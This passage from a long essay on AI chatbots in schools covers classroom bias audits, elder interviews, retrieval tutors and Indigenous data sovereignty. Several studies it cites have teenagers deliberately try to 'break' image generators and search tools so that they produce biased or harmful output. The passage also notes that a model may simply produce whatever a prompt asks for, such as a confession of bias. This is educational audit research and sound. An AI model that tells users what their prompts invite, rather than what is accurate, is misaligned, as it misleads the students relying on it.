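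Burzlaff designs his assignments so that the AI will fail, and a student who beats it every week may start to overrate herself. How far she should trust her own account depends on how reliable she and the chatbot each are on the question. A teacher can guard against overconfidence by including some questions that the chatbot answers correctly and the students get wrong.

### Classroom audits

In a classroom audit, students vary prompts systematically and record patterns in the answers. Yu (2024), in a poster about a summer workshop with 12 teenagers, lists five steps. A class could apply them to stories about coastal families:

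1. **Hypothesise.** Students write down what they expect, for instance that a chatbot will make fishing families poor.
2. **Design inputs.** They write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "a girl from a fishing village" and "a girl from the capital".
3. **Test.** They run each prompt several times, in a new conversation each time, and save every answer.
4. **Analyse.** They agree what to count before they read the answers, and then count it.
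5. **Report.** They present the results to someone who can use them, if only another class.

Yu found that the teenagers moved back and forth between the steps, and suggests adding reflection as a sixth.

In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave 17 teenagers, aged 13 to 17, a two-hour workshop. They asked them to "break" an image generator, Google Images and Google's search suggestions by getting each tool to produce something wrong, harmful or open to disagreement. The teenagers logged each input, the output and whether they thought they had broken the tool. They then had a 15-minute lesson on bias and tried again for about half as long.

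Before the lesson, 11.4 per cent of the teenagers' prompts (about 13 of 114) concerned identity, such as race, gender or occupation. Afterwards, 48.4 per cent did (about 31 of 64), so the number rose even though they had less time. The share of problems they identified as harmful bias doubled, from about 35 to 70 per cent.

Solyst and colleagues treat this as evidence of critical AI literacy, but the teenagers may just have been following the lesson's examples, including an image search for "secretary" that returned mostly white women. The study had no control group, so some of the change could also have come from practice. Prompts that checked facts fell from about 19 to three. This would be a loss for Teresa, because the month in her chatbot's answer is a factual claim that a student looking only for stereotypes could miss.

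Some of the best audits drew on what the teenagers already knew well. One girl who crocheted asked for pictures of crocheted clothes and saw that they had no recognisable stitches. Another knew sharks well enough to notice that the image generator had drawn the wrong species. The teenagers marked 32 log entries as successful breaks, and the researchers agreed with all of them. This suggests that the teenagers rarely raised false alarms, but it doesn't show how many problems they missed.

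In longer projects, teenagers have audited AI systems themselves. In *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024), 13 teenagers built and audited simple AI applications over two weeks, and did auditing tasks in interviews before and after. In a later study, *Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues), 14 teenagers ran about 1,200 tests on the model behind TikTok's filters. The researchers audited the model themselves and reached similar conclusions, which gives some reason to think that teenagers can audit accurately, given two weeks and expert help.

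A class with one hour is more likely to mistake chance for a pattern. Suppose a chatbot makes half its characters poor, wherever they come from. If a group runs the prompt twice for each of two places, there is a one in eight chance that both characters from one place will be poor and neither from the other. In a class of ten groups, at least one would probably get this result (about a 74 per cent chance) and present it as bias. If each group runs the prompt five times for each place, its chance of a split this complete falls to one in 512. Pooling the class's results would help even more.

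Students can also set down their own experience first and then audit an AI tool's answers against it. For *Grillz on a hijabi* (2025), Solyst, Fong and colleagues ran a three-day fashion workshop with five Black Muslim girls, aged 14 to 18. The girls drew their own style on paper before they asked ChatGPT and other tools for pictures of it. They then recorded each prompt, whether they liked the result and why.

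Because the girls knew what they wanted, they could say exactly what was wrong. One headscarf left a fringe showing when it should have covered the hair, and dresses that were meant to be modest exposed the chest. The people in the pictures were mostly white unless the girls asked for something else, and sometimes even when they did. One girl had to expand her prompt from "gothic dress" to "long red gothic spooky web dress modest hijab" before she got a suitable picture. The girls also loved some of the images, including one of a woman wearing a hijab and grillz (decorative covers for the teeth).

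Their explanations were less well supported than their observations. One girl suggested that white girls probably make up most of the training data. This is plausible, but the researchers had taught the group about training data earlier in the workshop, and nobody checked the data itself. In a classroom audit, such an explanation belongs under "hypothesise", as something to test next.

Some lessons of this kind do not use prompts. Higgs, Kaimana and Isero (2026), in *Leveraging Onto-Epistemic Heterogeneity for "Outward" Exploration*, studied a three-month unit for 69 students in two final-year English classes. The students discussed how TikTok chooses videos and compared its influence with Iago's manipulation of Othello. In 89 per cent of the 62 final essays, they looked beyond their own use of technology to its effects on communities. The essay question asked them to consider their communities,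 however, so this figure is less informative than it seems. The unit was also about algorithms in general, so the study does not show whether the students became better at judging a chatbot's answer.

### Counterstories and confessions

Some teachers want students to prompt models for what audits show is missing. Zulfiqar and Hum (2026), in *Generative AI Tools Are Color-Blind* (the title is the belief they reject), recommend prompts based on counterstorytelling, telling a story from a marginalised group's experience to challenge the dominant account. Students ask a chatbot to identify biases in its own answers and to name people who have challenged dominant histories. They then ask about racism in institutions such as schools, and finally request a story from the point of view of people who often go unheard. They share their prompts with classmates and revise them if the first answer is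 poor.

The chapter gives six sample prompts with replies from ChatGPT 5, but no results from students. Some of the replies would give students useful leads. One mentions the Chicano Movement of the 1960s, which challenged American histories that ignored the labour struggles of Mexican Americans. A student who had never heard of the movement could look it up.

ChatGPT's reply to the first prompt included the sentence "My responses often privilege Western academic frameworks". It added that an answer about climate migration might cite theories from rich countries and overlook oral histories from coastal Bangladesh. This reply needs to be read with more care because the prompt asked for biases, and a model trained to be helpful will usually supply what the prompt asks for. ChatGPT generated the reply without inspecting its training data or counting its past answers, and the text probably resembles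 the critical essays it learned from.

A class can still treat the chatbot's statement that it is biased as a hypothesis to test. Students could ask about climate migration in ten new conversations, without mentioning bias, and count how many answers include oral histories from Bangladesh. They could also ask the chatbot to explain why its answers are fair to every culture. If that explanation is just as fluent, they will see why neither statement is evidence of bias or fairness.

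Asking a model to write in a marginalised voice carries a different risk, because it may produce a stereotype, as models did when they wrote posts as disabled people. Zulfiqar and Hum requested a story that amplifies seldom-heard perspectives, and ChatGPT proposed one about a Black domestic worker in the 1940s. The passage they print mentions economic exploitation and her crucial role in "sustaining families and communities", but not the sexual harassment by white employers that Nancy White described in her oral history. Students who read only the chatbot's version might find it moving and look no further, but reading White's words as well could help them see what is missing.

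Zulfiqar and Hum ask for chatbot stories from marginalised perspectives, which is odd because they begin by denying that these tools can truly tell such stories. They would presumably reply that students improve the stories by revising the prompts, but revision only helps if someone in the classroom knows what a better story would contain. It is safer to start with a story by a person who has had the experience, and then ask students what the chatbot's version changes.

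In Tanksley's five-week summer course in California, students told the counterstories themselves. *This Kind of Technology Can… Treat Students Like Threats* (2026) describes how 46 Black high-school students wrote weekly journals about articles on technology and race. The teachers encouraged them to "fact check" the articles against their own experience and told them they did not have to agree. To encourage candid answers, the teachers did not grade the journals or set a length or style. Small groups also recorded video blogs after class.

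One article covered the software schools use to block websites. A student named Taj wrote that his school's filter had blocked pages on Malcolm X and the Black Panther Party. Iyana's mostly Black public school shared a campus with a mostly white charter school, and when she switched to the charter school's Wi-Fi, the restrictions disappeared.

Iyana's comparison is good evidence that the two networks had different rules, but it does not show why. Other students reported that filters had blocked a scholarship site and a coding site, so some of the blocking may be indiscriminate rather than aimed at Black history. A class could test this by trying the same list of pages on both networks. The researchers analysed what the students said and wrote about AI in their schools, but did not test whether the course made the students better at checking claims.

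### Asking elders and family

Students who lack the relevant experience can interview a relative or community expert who has it. They note how that person knows and, with permission, bring the account to class. The class then compares it with the chatbot's answer.

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held workshops with 22 teachers at two state schools on O'ahu, Hawai'i. One teacher wants students to treat AI as "a resource but not the only resource". The teachers also encouraged students learning about Hawaiian culture to speak to elders and learn stories passed down orally.

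These teachers had seen why students need other sources. One used ChatGPT to plan lessons on *mo'olelo*, or traditional stories. ChatGPT described a story in which Maui finds the Hawaiian islands using details from another in which he captures the sun. She noticed the mistake because she knew both stories, but a student who knew neither would have had to ask somebody.

Another teacher said that a reader judging a written account of a proverb, which people may interpret differently, should ask who the author's *kumu*, or teacher, was. Without knowing that, "you wouldn't trust it". This way of knowing has its own method of checking sources. Asking elders who taught them also shows whether those who agree learned separately or count as a single source, like relatives who all repeat what Teresa's grandmother told them.

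Working in a local school does not guarantee local knowledge. The researchers showed the teachers a maths puzzle that an AI tool had written for ten-year-olds in Honolulu, about children picking pineapples. Most found the pineapples offensive because of the part that plantations played in Hawai'i's colonisation, but some said they saw no bias. The puzzle also contains a mathematical error, which no teacher is reported to have raised. Malia picks four more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28, so Kai must have picked 4.8. Any pupil could find this error by working through the puzzle, but many would need to talk to someone who knows the history to understand why teachers objected to the pineapples.

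Schools invited families to share their knowledge long before chatbots. Around 1990, researchers and teachers in Tucson, Arizona, visited the homes of Mexican American pupils to learn about the skills in their households. One mother later taught the class to make a Mexican sweet, and the pupils then compared the ingredients of Mexican and American sweets. The lesson drew on a family's knowledge, but the pupils did not use it to check a machine's answers. Zhao and colleagues worked only with teachers, so their study doesn't show what students learn from comparing an elder's account with an AI answer.

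An interview can fail because the elder is wrong or because the student has no relative nearby who knows the topic. People may also disagree, as the O'ahu teachers learned from disapproval of surfing in a Hawaiian-language newspaper. Asking two people who learned separately helps catch errors, and letting the class share interviews helps students who have nobody to ask. Some knowledge should stay in the family or community, so the student has to ask what she may repeat and to whom.

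### Assessing the comparison

Students have little reason to check AI answers against their experience if the teacher marks only the final answer. Kanoh (2025), in *Pedagogy in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that classroom routines determine who gets believed, and proposes a "justice-and-care framework" that makes students' reasoning part of the mark. A student first briefly records her own ideas. If she then uses AI, she briefly explains how, and treats its output as "mediation, not evidence". She adds a paragraph on how she verified her claims, with more checking where more is at stake, and then defends her work aloud for a few minutes.

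If a school bans AI, the student leaves out the part about using it and does the rest. Kanoh thinks this matters because students often use AI secretly when it is banned, which damages trust. The routines also mean the teacher doesn't have to rely on an AI detector.

In *Perspectives from South Africa on GenAI in Higher Education* (Hayes, Earle and colleagues, 2025), some South African academics make a related proposal for assignments in which students explain their thinking and connect theory with experience. One contributor blames the older system for rewarding correct answers above all else, and says AI has only made it easier for students to supply them. The answer key used by Teresa's teacher has this problem, because a student who copied "after March" would get full marks and Teresa would get none.

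Kanoh's framework is a proposal, with suggestions for how to evaluate it, and it has some likely weaknesses. A student can write the "first" record last, or have a chatbot produce it, unless she writes it by hand in class. An oral defence may favour confident speakers of the school's language, and a teacher who is prejudiced against a student's accent would repeat the testimonial injustice the exercise is meant to reduce. Letting students use notes, objects or their home language would help, as would marking their evidence rather than their fluency.

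eCampusOntario's *Finding Diverse Voices Using Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a 2025 open textbook, includes an exercise that takes only a few minutes. Students ask a chatbot whether university students should use AI to learn about "knowledge justice", then compare the reply with one that a chapter author received. Her reply was fairly impressive, but she had been discussing the subject with her ChatGPT for a long time. The exercise shows students that they may not get the same good answer that a teacher gets on her own account.

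The two replies may also differ because the models differ, or because chatbots choose words partly at random. To separate these causes, each student can ask the question several times with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched off. If the answers vary as much within one account as between accounts, the exercise has shown the effect of chance rather than personalisation. The textbook also advises against using AI at all to search for diverse forms of knowledge, advice that would be hardest on students without a good library.

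### Who does the correcting

Most of these practices rely on somebody to point out the AI's mistakes, and a teacher may keep choosing the same students. Berenstain calls it "epistemic exploitation" when privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about their oppression. The work is unpaid and often distressing, and people who refuse may be penalised. A teacher who asks his only Black student to explain to the class why an image is racist comes close to this, because he also decides her mark.

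Teresa's explanation of the spawning season is a milder case because it concerns fish rather than oppression, and she may enjoy giving it. Having to correct the chatbot every time the class discussed the sea would become a burden. The company that makes the chatbot might also benefit from her corrections without paying her.

Researchers have usually paid for such help. The teachers in Hawai'i each received a $40 gift card for an hour, and the 17 young auditors earned $10 an hour. The girls in the fashion workshop got $50 for three four-hour days, or about $4 an hour, though they were also attending a programme they had chosen. In that study, Solyst and colleagues state that the people AI harms are not responsible for fixing it. A school can pay an elder who gives up an afternoon, even though it cannot easily pay its pupils for classwork.

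Payment does not help a student who feels unable to refuse. A better approach would be to have every student check the AI on something she knows well, as the girls who knew crochet and sharks did, so that Teresa is one expert among thirty. The teacher can invite accounts instead of calling on people, accept written notes instead of speeches, and let anyone pass without giving a reason. He should also read what members of the community have already published, so that students do not have to explain the basics to him.

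A teacher who never asks Teresa about her experience, to spare her feelings, could leave her as unheard as someone who isn't asked because of prejudice. An open invitation that students are really free to decline avoids most of both problems.

### What researchers have measured

None of these studies compared students who used a practice with similar students who did not. The best evidence therefore shows what students did during a workshop or unit, not whether the practice improved their judgement.

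| Practice | Participants | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watching testimony before using AI | One university seminar | The teacher's own account |
| Audit of images and search | 17 teenagers | Prompts before and after a short lesson |
| Audit of TikTok filters | 14 teenagers | About 1,200 tests and the students' conclusions |
| Fashion workshop | 5 girls | Conversations, worksheets and 131 images |
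| Journals and video blogs | 46 students | Interviews and students' own accounts |
| English unit on algorithms | 69 students | Surveys, discussions and 62 essays |
| Counterstorytelling prompts | None reported | Six sample replies from ChatGPT |
| Interviews with elders | 22 teachers, no students | Teachers' recommendations |
| Kanoh's framework and the Ontario exercise | None reported | Proposals only |

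A fair test should include correct AI answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose students judge 20 answers, 15 of which are correct. A student who has learned to distrust everything will catch all five errors but also reject the 15 correct answers. Her score would be perfect if researchers counted only the errors she caught. They should count both the wrong answers students accept and the correct ones they reject, and repeat the test some weeks later on a topic the lesson did not cover.

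### A lesson on the spawning season

Teresa's biology teacher could combine several of these practices in two lessons about a week apart, though nobody has tested this sequence.

1. **Before any AI (20 minutes).** Each student picks a question about something local, such as when a fish spawns or which road floods first. She writes her answer on a record sheet, how she knows, and what would change her mind.
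2. **At home.** She asks someone who has seen the thing for themselves, and finds out who taught them and whether anyone disagrees. She also asks what she may share. A student who would rather not ask family can use a classmate's interview or a published account.
3. **With the chatbot (25 minutes).** She asks her question without naming a place, and then again with the place named. She asks each version twice, in new conversations, and looks for the source behind the answer. She does not type in anything that her family wants kept private.
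4. **Comparison (25 minutes).** In pairs, students check whether the person and the chatbot are answering the same question and whether they rely on the same source. They then decide what observation would settle the disagreement.
5. **Answer.** She writes what she now thinks. The teacher marks her evidence and reasoning, whichever side she takes.

Teresa's sheet might look like this, with invented entries.

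| Record sheet | Teresa's entry |
|---|---|
| My answer before using AI | Before March, when the wind sets in |
| How I know | I help gut the catch. The females are full of ripe eggs before March and empty by the end of it |
| Whom I asked, and who taught them | My aunt, who works on another boat. Her mother taught her, but she has also looked for herself |
| Who disagrees | My uncle saw some full females in April last year |
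| What I may not share | Where we fish |
| AI answer, no place named | After March, both times |
| AI answer, our coast named | After March once, "varies locally" once |
| Source of the AI answer | A web page about the species, with samples from a colder coast |
| What would settle it | The date we first find empty females, and the date the wind sets in, this year and next |
| What I think now | The web page may not apply here, but our evidence does not show the exact date |

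The last entry is better than both original answers. Finding ripe eggs before March and no eggs at the end of the month is consistent with a fish that spawns during March, a possibility the question left out. Teresa might not have noticed this if her teacher had simply believed either her or the chatbot.

The teacher should include at least one question on which the chatbot is right and what a student learned at home is wrong. For example, a student may have learned that a silver spoon turns black in a pot of poisonous shellfish. If the chatbot replies that this test does not work, it is right, and the class should check this against public health advice rather than by experiment. Students who see the chatbot get one question wrong and another right on the same day are less likely to conclude that families always know best.

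If Teresa's examination board still expects "after March", her teacher should tell her so and explain where that answer comes from. The class can keep the sheet and fill in the dates as the boats come in. If the first empty females appear in mid-March, the family and the chatbot will each have been wrong by about a fortnight.

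## Designing learning tools around community knowledge and consent

If Teresa's school keeps its record sheets every year, it will build up dated observations of the fish and the wind on one coast that no chatbot has learned from. A developer could connect a chatbot to the sheets, and the next student who asked about spawning would get an answer that mentioned the wind. Teresa's aunt might be delighted, but she might also want to know who else could read the sheets, because a trawler company would pay well to learn when the fish gather.

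### Answers from a local collection

The usual way to make that connection is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (2025) describes a tutor that does this offline. Its developers cut textbooks into blocks. When a student types a question, the software finds the most similar blocks and adds them to the prompt. It measures similarity with an embedding model, like the one that compared Indian and American writers' texts. The language model needs no retraining, so a school can add a document and later delete it.

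Teachers can also decide how strictly the model keeps to the collection. The chatbot in *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) has a setting that limits it to the retrieved passages at the lowest value and lets it use anything the model learned in training at 100. Staff can read and correct its past replies. The method also works outside English. *From Textbook to Talkbot* (2026) describes a Greek-language chatbot that uses course materials to answer university students' questions.

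Chatbots of this kind can help students learn. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes by Using Wiki LLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 24 randomised studies that found a large effect on learning, although it was stronger in short trials than in long ones, so novelty may explain some of it. It also cites a materials science course in which a retrieval chatbot improved both actual and perceived learning. But these studies measured how well students learned what the course taught. A retrieval chatbot will also be more effective at teaching Teresa's classmates that the spawning season is "after March" if that is what the course pack says.

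Adding the community's own accounts to the collection may not be enough either. Suppose the collection holds both a marine biology textbook and the record sheets, and Teresa's inland cousin asks whether the fish spawns before or after March. A textbook passage containing "spawns" and "March" might score 0.82 for similarity to the question, while the aunt's account, that the females fill up when the wind sets in, scores 0.55. If the software passes only the best match to the model, the model never receives the aunt's account and still gives the default answer that the collection was meant to correct. A developer could fix this by always including a local passage when a question concerns the coast, but only if somebody has noticed the problem.

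Cutting documents into blocks also risks separating an elder's account from the context needed to understand it. A block might end just before she explains that what she says about the wind holds only for her bay, or that she learned it from her mother. Textbook paragraphs are less prone to this problem because they usually make sense on their own.

### A test programme in Hawaiian

The KĀʻEO programme tests pupils in Hawai'i's immersion schools, where all teaching is in Hawaiian. Its test writers are fluent in the language but are not statisticians, and its lead statistician does not speak Hawaiian. When the statistics showed that a question was working badly, very few people could work out why. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann, 2025) describes how the programme used retrieval to address this problem. The tool is for test writers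 rather than pupils, but it is a working example of AI under a community's rules.

In October 2025, the team examined 58 questions that the statistician had flagged in Hawaiian language arts, mathematics and science. They used Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents its users supply, and gave it about 50 to 70 documents for each subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no direct access to the secure test materials, then turned the analyses into plain advice for test writers. The programme's policy required people to check every output, and nothing reached the test writers until staff who knew the language and culture had approved it.

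The tools were most useful on structure, where they identified mathematics questions that the programme had classed as simple but required several calculations in a row, and suggested splitting them into parts. They did worse on language. Two third-grade questions barely separated strong pupils from weak ones, and NotebookLM's analysis attributed this to fine distinctions between similar Hawaiian expressions. The advice for test writers labelled these "Fine Grammatical Traps". Staff saw that the analysis had treated some constructions as faults because they might be errors in English, although Hawaiian speakers value them highly as language skills. They kept this advice out of the training for test writers. Without their check, the programme might have stopped testing language skills that its own community wanted children to learn.

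All six sets of advice passed review, including the one with the grammatical mistake, so the standard for passing was not very demanding. Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann did not measure how often reviewers agreed or whether the revised questions worked better. Their study provides good evidence that reviewers can catch this kind of error, but no evidence yet that pupils benefit.

### Models for a local language

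Retrieval gives a model new documents but does not make it better at processing the language they are written in. Kūkea-Shultz and Brockmann suggest that a later project could use models trained further on Hawaiian texts under local stewardship. They doubt that more Hawaiian text would be enough for a model to handle the language's figurative and layered meanings. Sarvam-M's suggestion of a barbecue for India's Independence Day supports their caution.

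Good text is also becoming harder to find. Academica Group's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property* reports that Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates Anishinaabemowin language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Canada, ordered a language book from Amazon whose content had been generated by an AI tool. The translations were too inaccurate for learners to use the book. People are selling similar books for Plains Cree, Inuktitut and Yurok. A few dozen bad books matter more in a language with few books than in English, which has millions. If a language had 100 genuine books, 25 fakes would make up a fifth of the total, and a developer who collected everything available would train the next model on them.

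Someone who knows the language therefore has to choose the text, so a local model takes more time and money to build than you would expect from its size. The model could still help a student who now gets worse answers in her own language than in English, but it would do little for Teresa's cousin, who already speaks the chatbot's language and lacks only one idea.

### Answers that set out more than one framework

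*Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) proposes a design framework for AI systems that draw on several kinds of knowledge. Lockwood argues that no AI system can be neutral, because all knowledge comes from a particular perspective. In her view, developers who try to remove bias usually leave the dominant assumptions in place. She recommends that they add perspectives instead and show whose knowledge a system contains, so that people can contest it.

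Her process has three stages. In "Equity Archaeology", developers trace whose knowledge went into a system and whose was left out. In "Co-Creating Meaning", the people the system affects help define the problem and what would count as success. "Ongoing Accountability" lasts as long as the system is in use, for instance through a community board that can trigger a redesign. For Teresa's chatbot, the first stage might reveal that its data on the fish came from a colder coast. The second would bring in the fishing crews, and the third would compare the chatbot's answers with the eggs each season.

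Lockwood's cases are illustrations rather than trials. In one, she observes that dengue forecasts usually rely on official figures, though social media often give earlier signs of an outbreak. This is a good argument for using more sources, but it fits less well with her claims that "reality is not singular or fixed" and that the goal is not to choose a correct worldview, because health officials would have to compare a forecast with the number of people who fell ill to learn whether social media had improved it. Her own third stage includes that comparison. A second biased source also helps only if it does not share the first one's errors.

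A learning tool would need a rule for when to give several answers. It can answer "What gives life to the body?" from both biology and Akan thought, naming each, because they address different questions. The spawning season is a matter of fact, so the tool should give both claims about March with the evidence for each and explain what observation would settle the dispute. If it merely listed them as two perspectives, Teresa's class might conclude that the eggs are a matter of opinion. In the case of the silver spoon and the shellfish, presenting the claims that way could lead to somebody being poisoned.

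Developers also have to decide whose frameworks to include. Kay and colleagues recommend consulting a diverse and representative sample of the public about the values a model should follow, because rules written only by dominant groups carry a high risk of hermeneutical injustice. But a representative sample may give small communities little or no influence. If one person in a thousand belongs to a community, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of including none of its members, and if it includes one, the other 999 people can outvote her. Developers would have to invite such communities deliberately and weigh what they say by its relevance rather than by how many people say it.

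### Notices about thin coverage

Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes, but the warning is the same for every question, so it doesn't help a teacher decide which answers to doubt. According to an expert in CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026), it can be difficult for any user to tell how accurate or authentic AI-generated information about these cultures is.

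A coverage notice would be more specific than a general warning. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 biology questions. It is right on 90 per cent of the 80 that concern well-studied subjects and 55 per cent of the 20 that concern local matters, so its overall accuracy is 83 per cent. Suppose also that Teresa's family is right on 80 per cent of local questions. When they disagree with the chatbot on one, a teacher who knows only its overall accuracy should give them a 45 per cent chance of being right, and he will mark Teresa wrong. If he knows its accuracy on local questions, he should put the chance at 77 per cent, under the same assumptions about independent errors as before. An honest general warning can therefore leave the chatbot with a credibility excess on local questions, where that excess does the most harm.

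To produce such a notice, a tool could check how many retrieved passages concern the place in the question, or how closely the passages match the question. Developers could also test the tool on questions from each region and publish the results. Kay and colleagues mention research on training models to hedge, or to decline questions outside what they know, and call for better documentation of how models work. Retrieval scores are the easiest of these signals to obtain, but they are unreliable because a passage about the same species on another coast may match Teresa's question closely.

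A notice that reads "I found no records from this coast" is more accurate than "There are no records from this coast", which goes beyond the tool's collection and is probably false, like Amazônia IA's statement that some Brazilian states had no recognised Indigenous artists. A useful notice would also direct the student to another source, such as the fishing cooperative. Researchers would then have to find out whether students read it. If it appears under every answer, students will probably learn to ignore it, as people ignore the current warning.

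### When a tool tries to fit the student

Some developers and teachers instead adapt the material to each student. In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, Aniefuna reported in November 2026 on a study by Candace Walkington and colleagues at Southern Methodist University. Seven middle-school mathematics teachers, with 521 students between them, used ChatGPT to rewrite problems around their students' interests. For a lesson on circles, radius and diameter, ChatGPT suggested Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of square blocks.

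A resourceful teacher might have rescued the idea by asking how many blocks it takes before a ring of squares looks round. More often, the suggestions were too broad. A problem about "video games" did not interest students who cared about one game or character. The teachers used ChatGPT to fill gaps in their own knowledge, asking it which streamers were popular and whether children still eat Takis, a spicy snack. They then spent extra time adapting its output and kept control of what went into the lesson. Walkington told Aniefuna that it was hard to say in general whether the saving was worth that time. Her team is now interested in designing custom models with students, which might produce references that "aren't cringe".

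The same thing can happen with a student's background. A tool that has been told only that Teresa comes from a fishing family may write her a sum about dividing a catch of 60 fish among five boats. The sum mentions her community without using anything its members know. The essay experiment showed that adding a label to the prompt can also lower the level of challenge. A question about how to date a season by a wind that arrives on a different day each year would be harder to write but much more interesting, and it would require her family's knowledge. A student can decide for herself whether to tell a chatbot which game she plays, but whether to share what her family knows about the fishing grounds is not her decision alone.

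### Who takes part in the design

Kay and colleagues propose a remedy for each form of injustice they describe. For amplified testimonial injustice, developers would first ask members of a group which stories people use to discredit them. They would then turn the stories into prompts, see whether a model repeats them, and take the results back to the group to judge how serious they are. Developers could also search the training data for the same stories to find which websites spread them. This process resembles a classroom audit, except that developers can act on what they find.

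Kay and colleagues consider countering deliberate fabrication with watermarks, which mark content as AI-generated, and with automated fact-checking, but they have doubts about both. A watermark identifies where a text came from but not whether it is true, and software that scores credibility may itself discredit marginalised speakers. To address access injustice, they recommend making good models available across regions and languages and keeping the quality of information consistent.

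Their most ambitious repair is for missing concepts. They suggest that models could help people explore and describe experiences that are hard to put into words, or retrieve similar experiences that others have agreed to share. Queerbot, the Taiwanese chatbot that drew on a community's own ideas, is a small example of such retrieval. They also suggest simulating other people's experiences to build empathy, which is riskier. When models wrote posts as disabled people, the posts were too cheerful, so a reader who felt empathy would have been responding to a false picture of disabled people's lives.

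Most of these repairs depend on affected people taking part, but taking part can give them very little influence. *Learning from the Margins* (Sathuluri, 2026) calls on international bodies to move "from consultation to co-creation" when they set the direction of AI in education. In a consultation, people comment on a tool that already has a purpose, whereas in co-creation they help decide the purpose and may decide that they do not want the tool. A practical test is whether anyone from the community can stop a release. The Hawaiian programme's staff had that power and blocked one piece of advice. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the AI industry has not adopted participatory methods to any meaningful extent.

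Communities can also decide what a tool will not do. Calgary Journal's *Create change why these Indigenous entrepreneurs are leaning into AI* (2026) describes a tool that the entrepreneur Gwin built with Indigenous elders and community members in Canada. It detects racist or false statements about Indigenous peoples, much as a spellchecker detects misspellings, and companies can add it to their own AI systems. It does not pass on what the elders teach, because Gwin never meant to "give away all of our knowledge for free". A school chatbot could likewise correct a false claim about a ceremony without describing the ceremony itself.

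### The dilemma of inclusion

Leaving a community's knowledge out of AI systems makes that knowledge invisible. For example, an AI asked for a picture of Indigenous people will probably show feathered headpieces and beadwork (United Nations, 2026). There are more than 476 million Indigenous people in thousands of communities, and a model that has learned little about them may reduce them all to a few stereotypes.

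Adding a community's knowledge to a language model can also wrong that community. A company may take the knowledge without asking. A model may repeat it without the conditions that made it true or the person who had the right to tell it. Charlton warns that AI tools could also share secret or sensitive knowledge that the community restricts. Cultural protocols are the rules on who may speak for a community's knowledge and how. Terri Janke, an Australian lawyer and Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam woman, argues in *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World* (2026) that using AI to produce a text compromises these protocols. A chatbot can take account of the fact that a story belongs to one family only if somebody has recorded this and a developer has built the tool to respect it.

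Indigenous data sovereignty is the main answer to this problem. *IKTRACE* (2026) defines it as the inherent right of Indigenous communities to govern how others collect, access and use data about their lands, cultures and knowledge. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out the four CARE principles in response to earlier data standards, which focused on making data easy to find and reuse. Any community that holds local knowledge could adopt these principles, and the table applies them to the school's record sheets.

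| CARE principle | What it would mean for the record sheets |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The fishing families gain something, such as better lessons or evidence to use in a dispute over quotas |
| Authority to control | The families decide who may read the sheets and can withdraw them |
| Responsibility | The school reports back on how it uses them and helps the families to manage them |
| Ethics | The school considers possible harm, such as outsiders finding the fishing grounds, before it shares anything |

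Some Māori technologists also object to the language of ownership. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on a workshop by Amber Craig, who regards information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, that people look after rather than own. Craig compares data collection with the colonial surveys that mapped Māori land before others took it. She fears that technology companies will sell Māori knowledge back to Māori "on the promise of being able to tell us about our mātauranga". At Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, her community is considering how to recover data about its land and water and host it on its own ground. An AI tutor that runs offline would suit that aim better than one that sends every question to a company's servers.

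Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put a similar idea into a licence. It collected hundreds of hours of spoken Māori from volunteers and used them to build speech recognition tools. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship, treats Te Hiku as the guardian of the data rather than its owner. Anyone who wants to use the data or tools needs permission, and the benefits should go to Māori. An ordinary open licence would let any company use the recordings, including those with far more money to build products from them. But the Kaitiakitanga licence covers only what Te Hiku holds, so it cannot stop a company from collecting Māori speech elsewhere on the web.

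Tribes in the United States are writing their own rules. Hughes (2026), in *AI threat goes beyond just misuse of data*, notes that these policies deal mostly with intellectual property and privacy.

### The case for refusal

As the school year began in Canada in September 2026, the columnist Niigaan Sinclair raised a broader objection, calling AI "basically theft" in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity* (Sinclair, 2026). He explains this as using other people's ideas and creations without their consent. He describes it as part of the conversations teachers now have with students every year about the ethics of using AI.

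Taken literally, the definition is too broad, since it includes a student who reads a library book and builds on its argument without asking the author. That is different from copying the book, removing the author's name and selling the contents. The charge is most convincing when a community has rules about who may tell a story and a company profits by ignoring them, and least convincing for ideas that people published because they wanted others to use them.

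Other critics doubt that the knowledge can survive the transfer even with permission. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026) quotes Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, who says that AI may provide information about Indigenous communities but "will never be an extension of our existence". An Indigenous elder quoted in UNDP's *From data subjects to digital sovereigns* makes a related point: "our libraries are the landscapes we inhabit". A model can reproduce the sentence "the fish spawn when this wind sets in", but it cannot observe a year when the wind comes and the fish do not. A community that relied on the model's copy would slowly lose the practice of observation that keeps its knowledge accurate.

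Values are as hard to transfer as facts. *Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance* (Ray and Ray, 2026) proposes a framework for governing AI based on Māori *kaitiakitanga* and Navajo *hózhó* (balance and harmony), and compares these principles with familiar ones such as fairness and transparency. Under this framework, developers would have to justify a model's size against its environmental cost. The Hawaiian programme already has a similar rule, which requires the educational value of using AI to justify the energy it takes.

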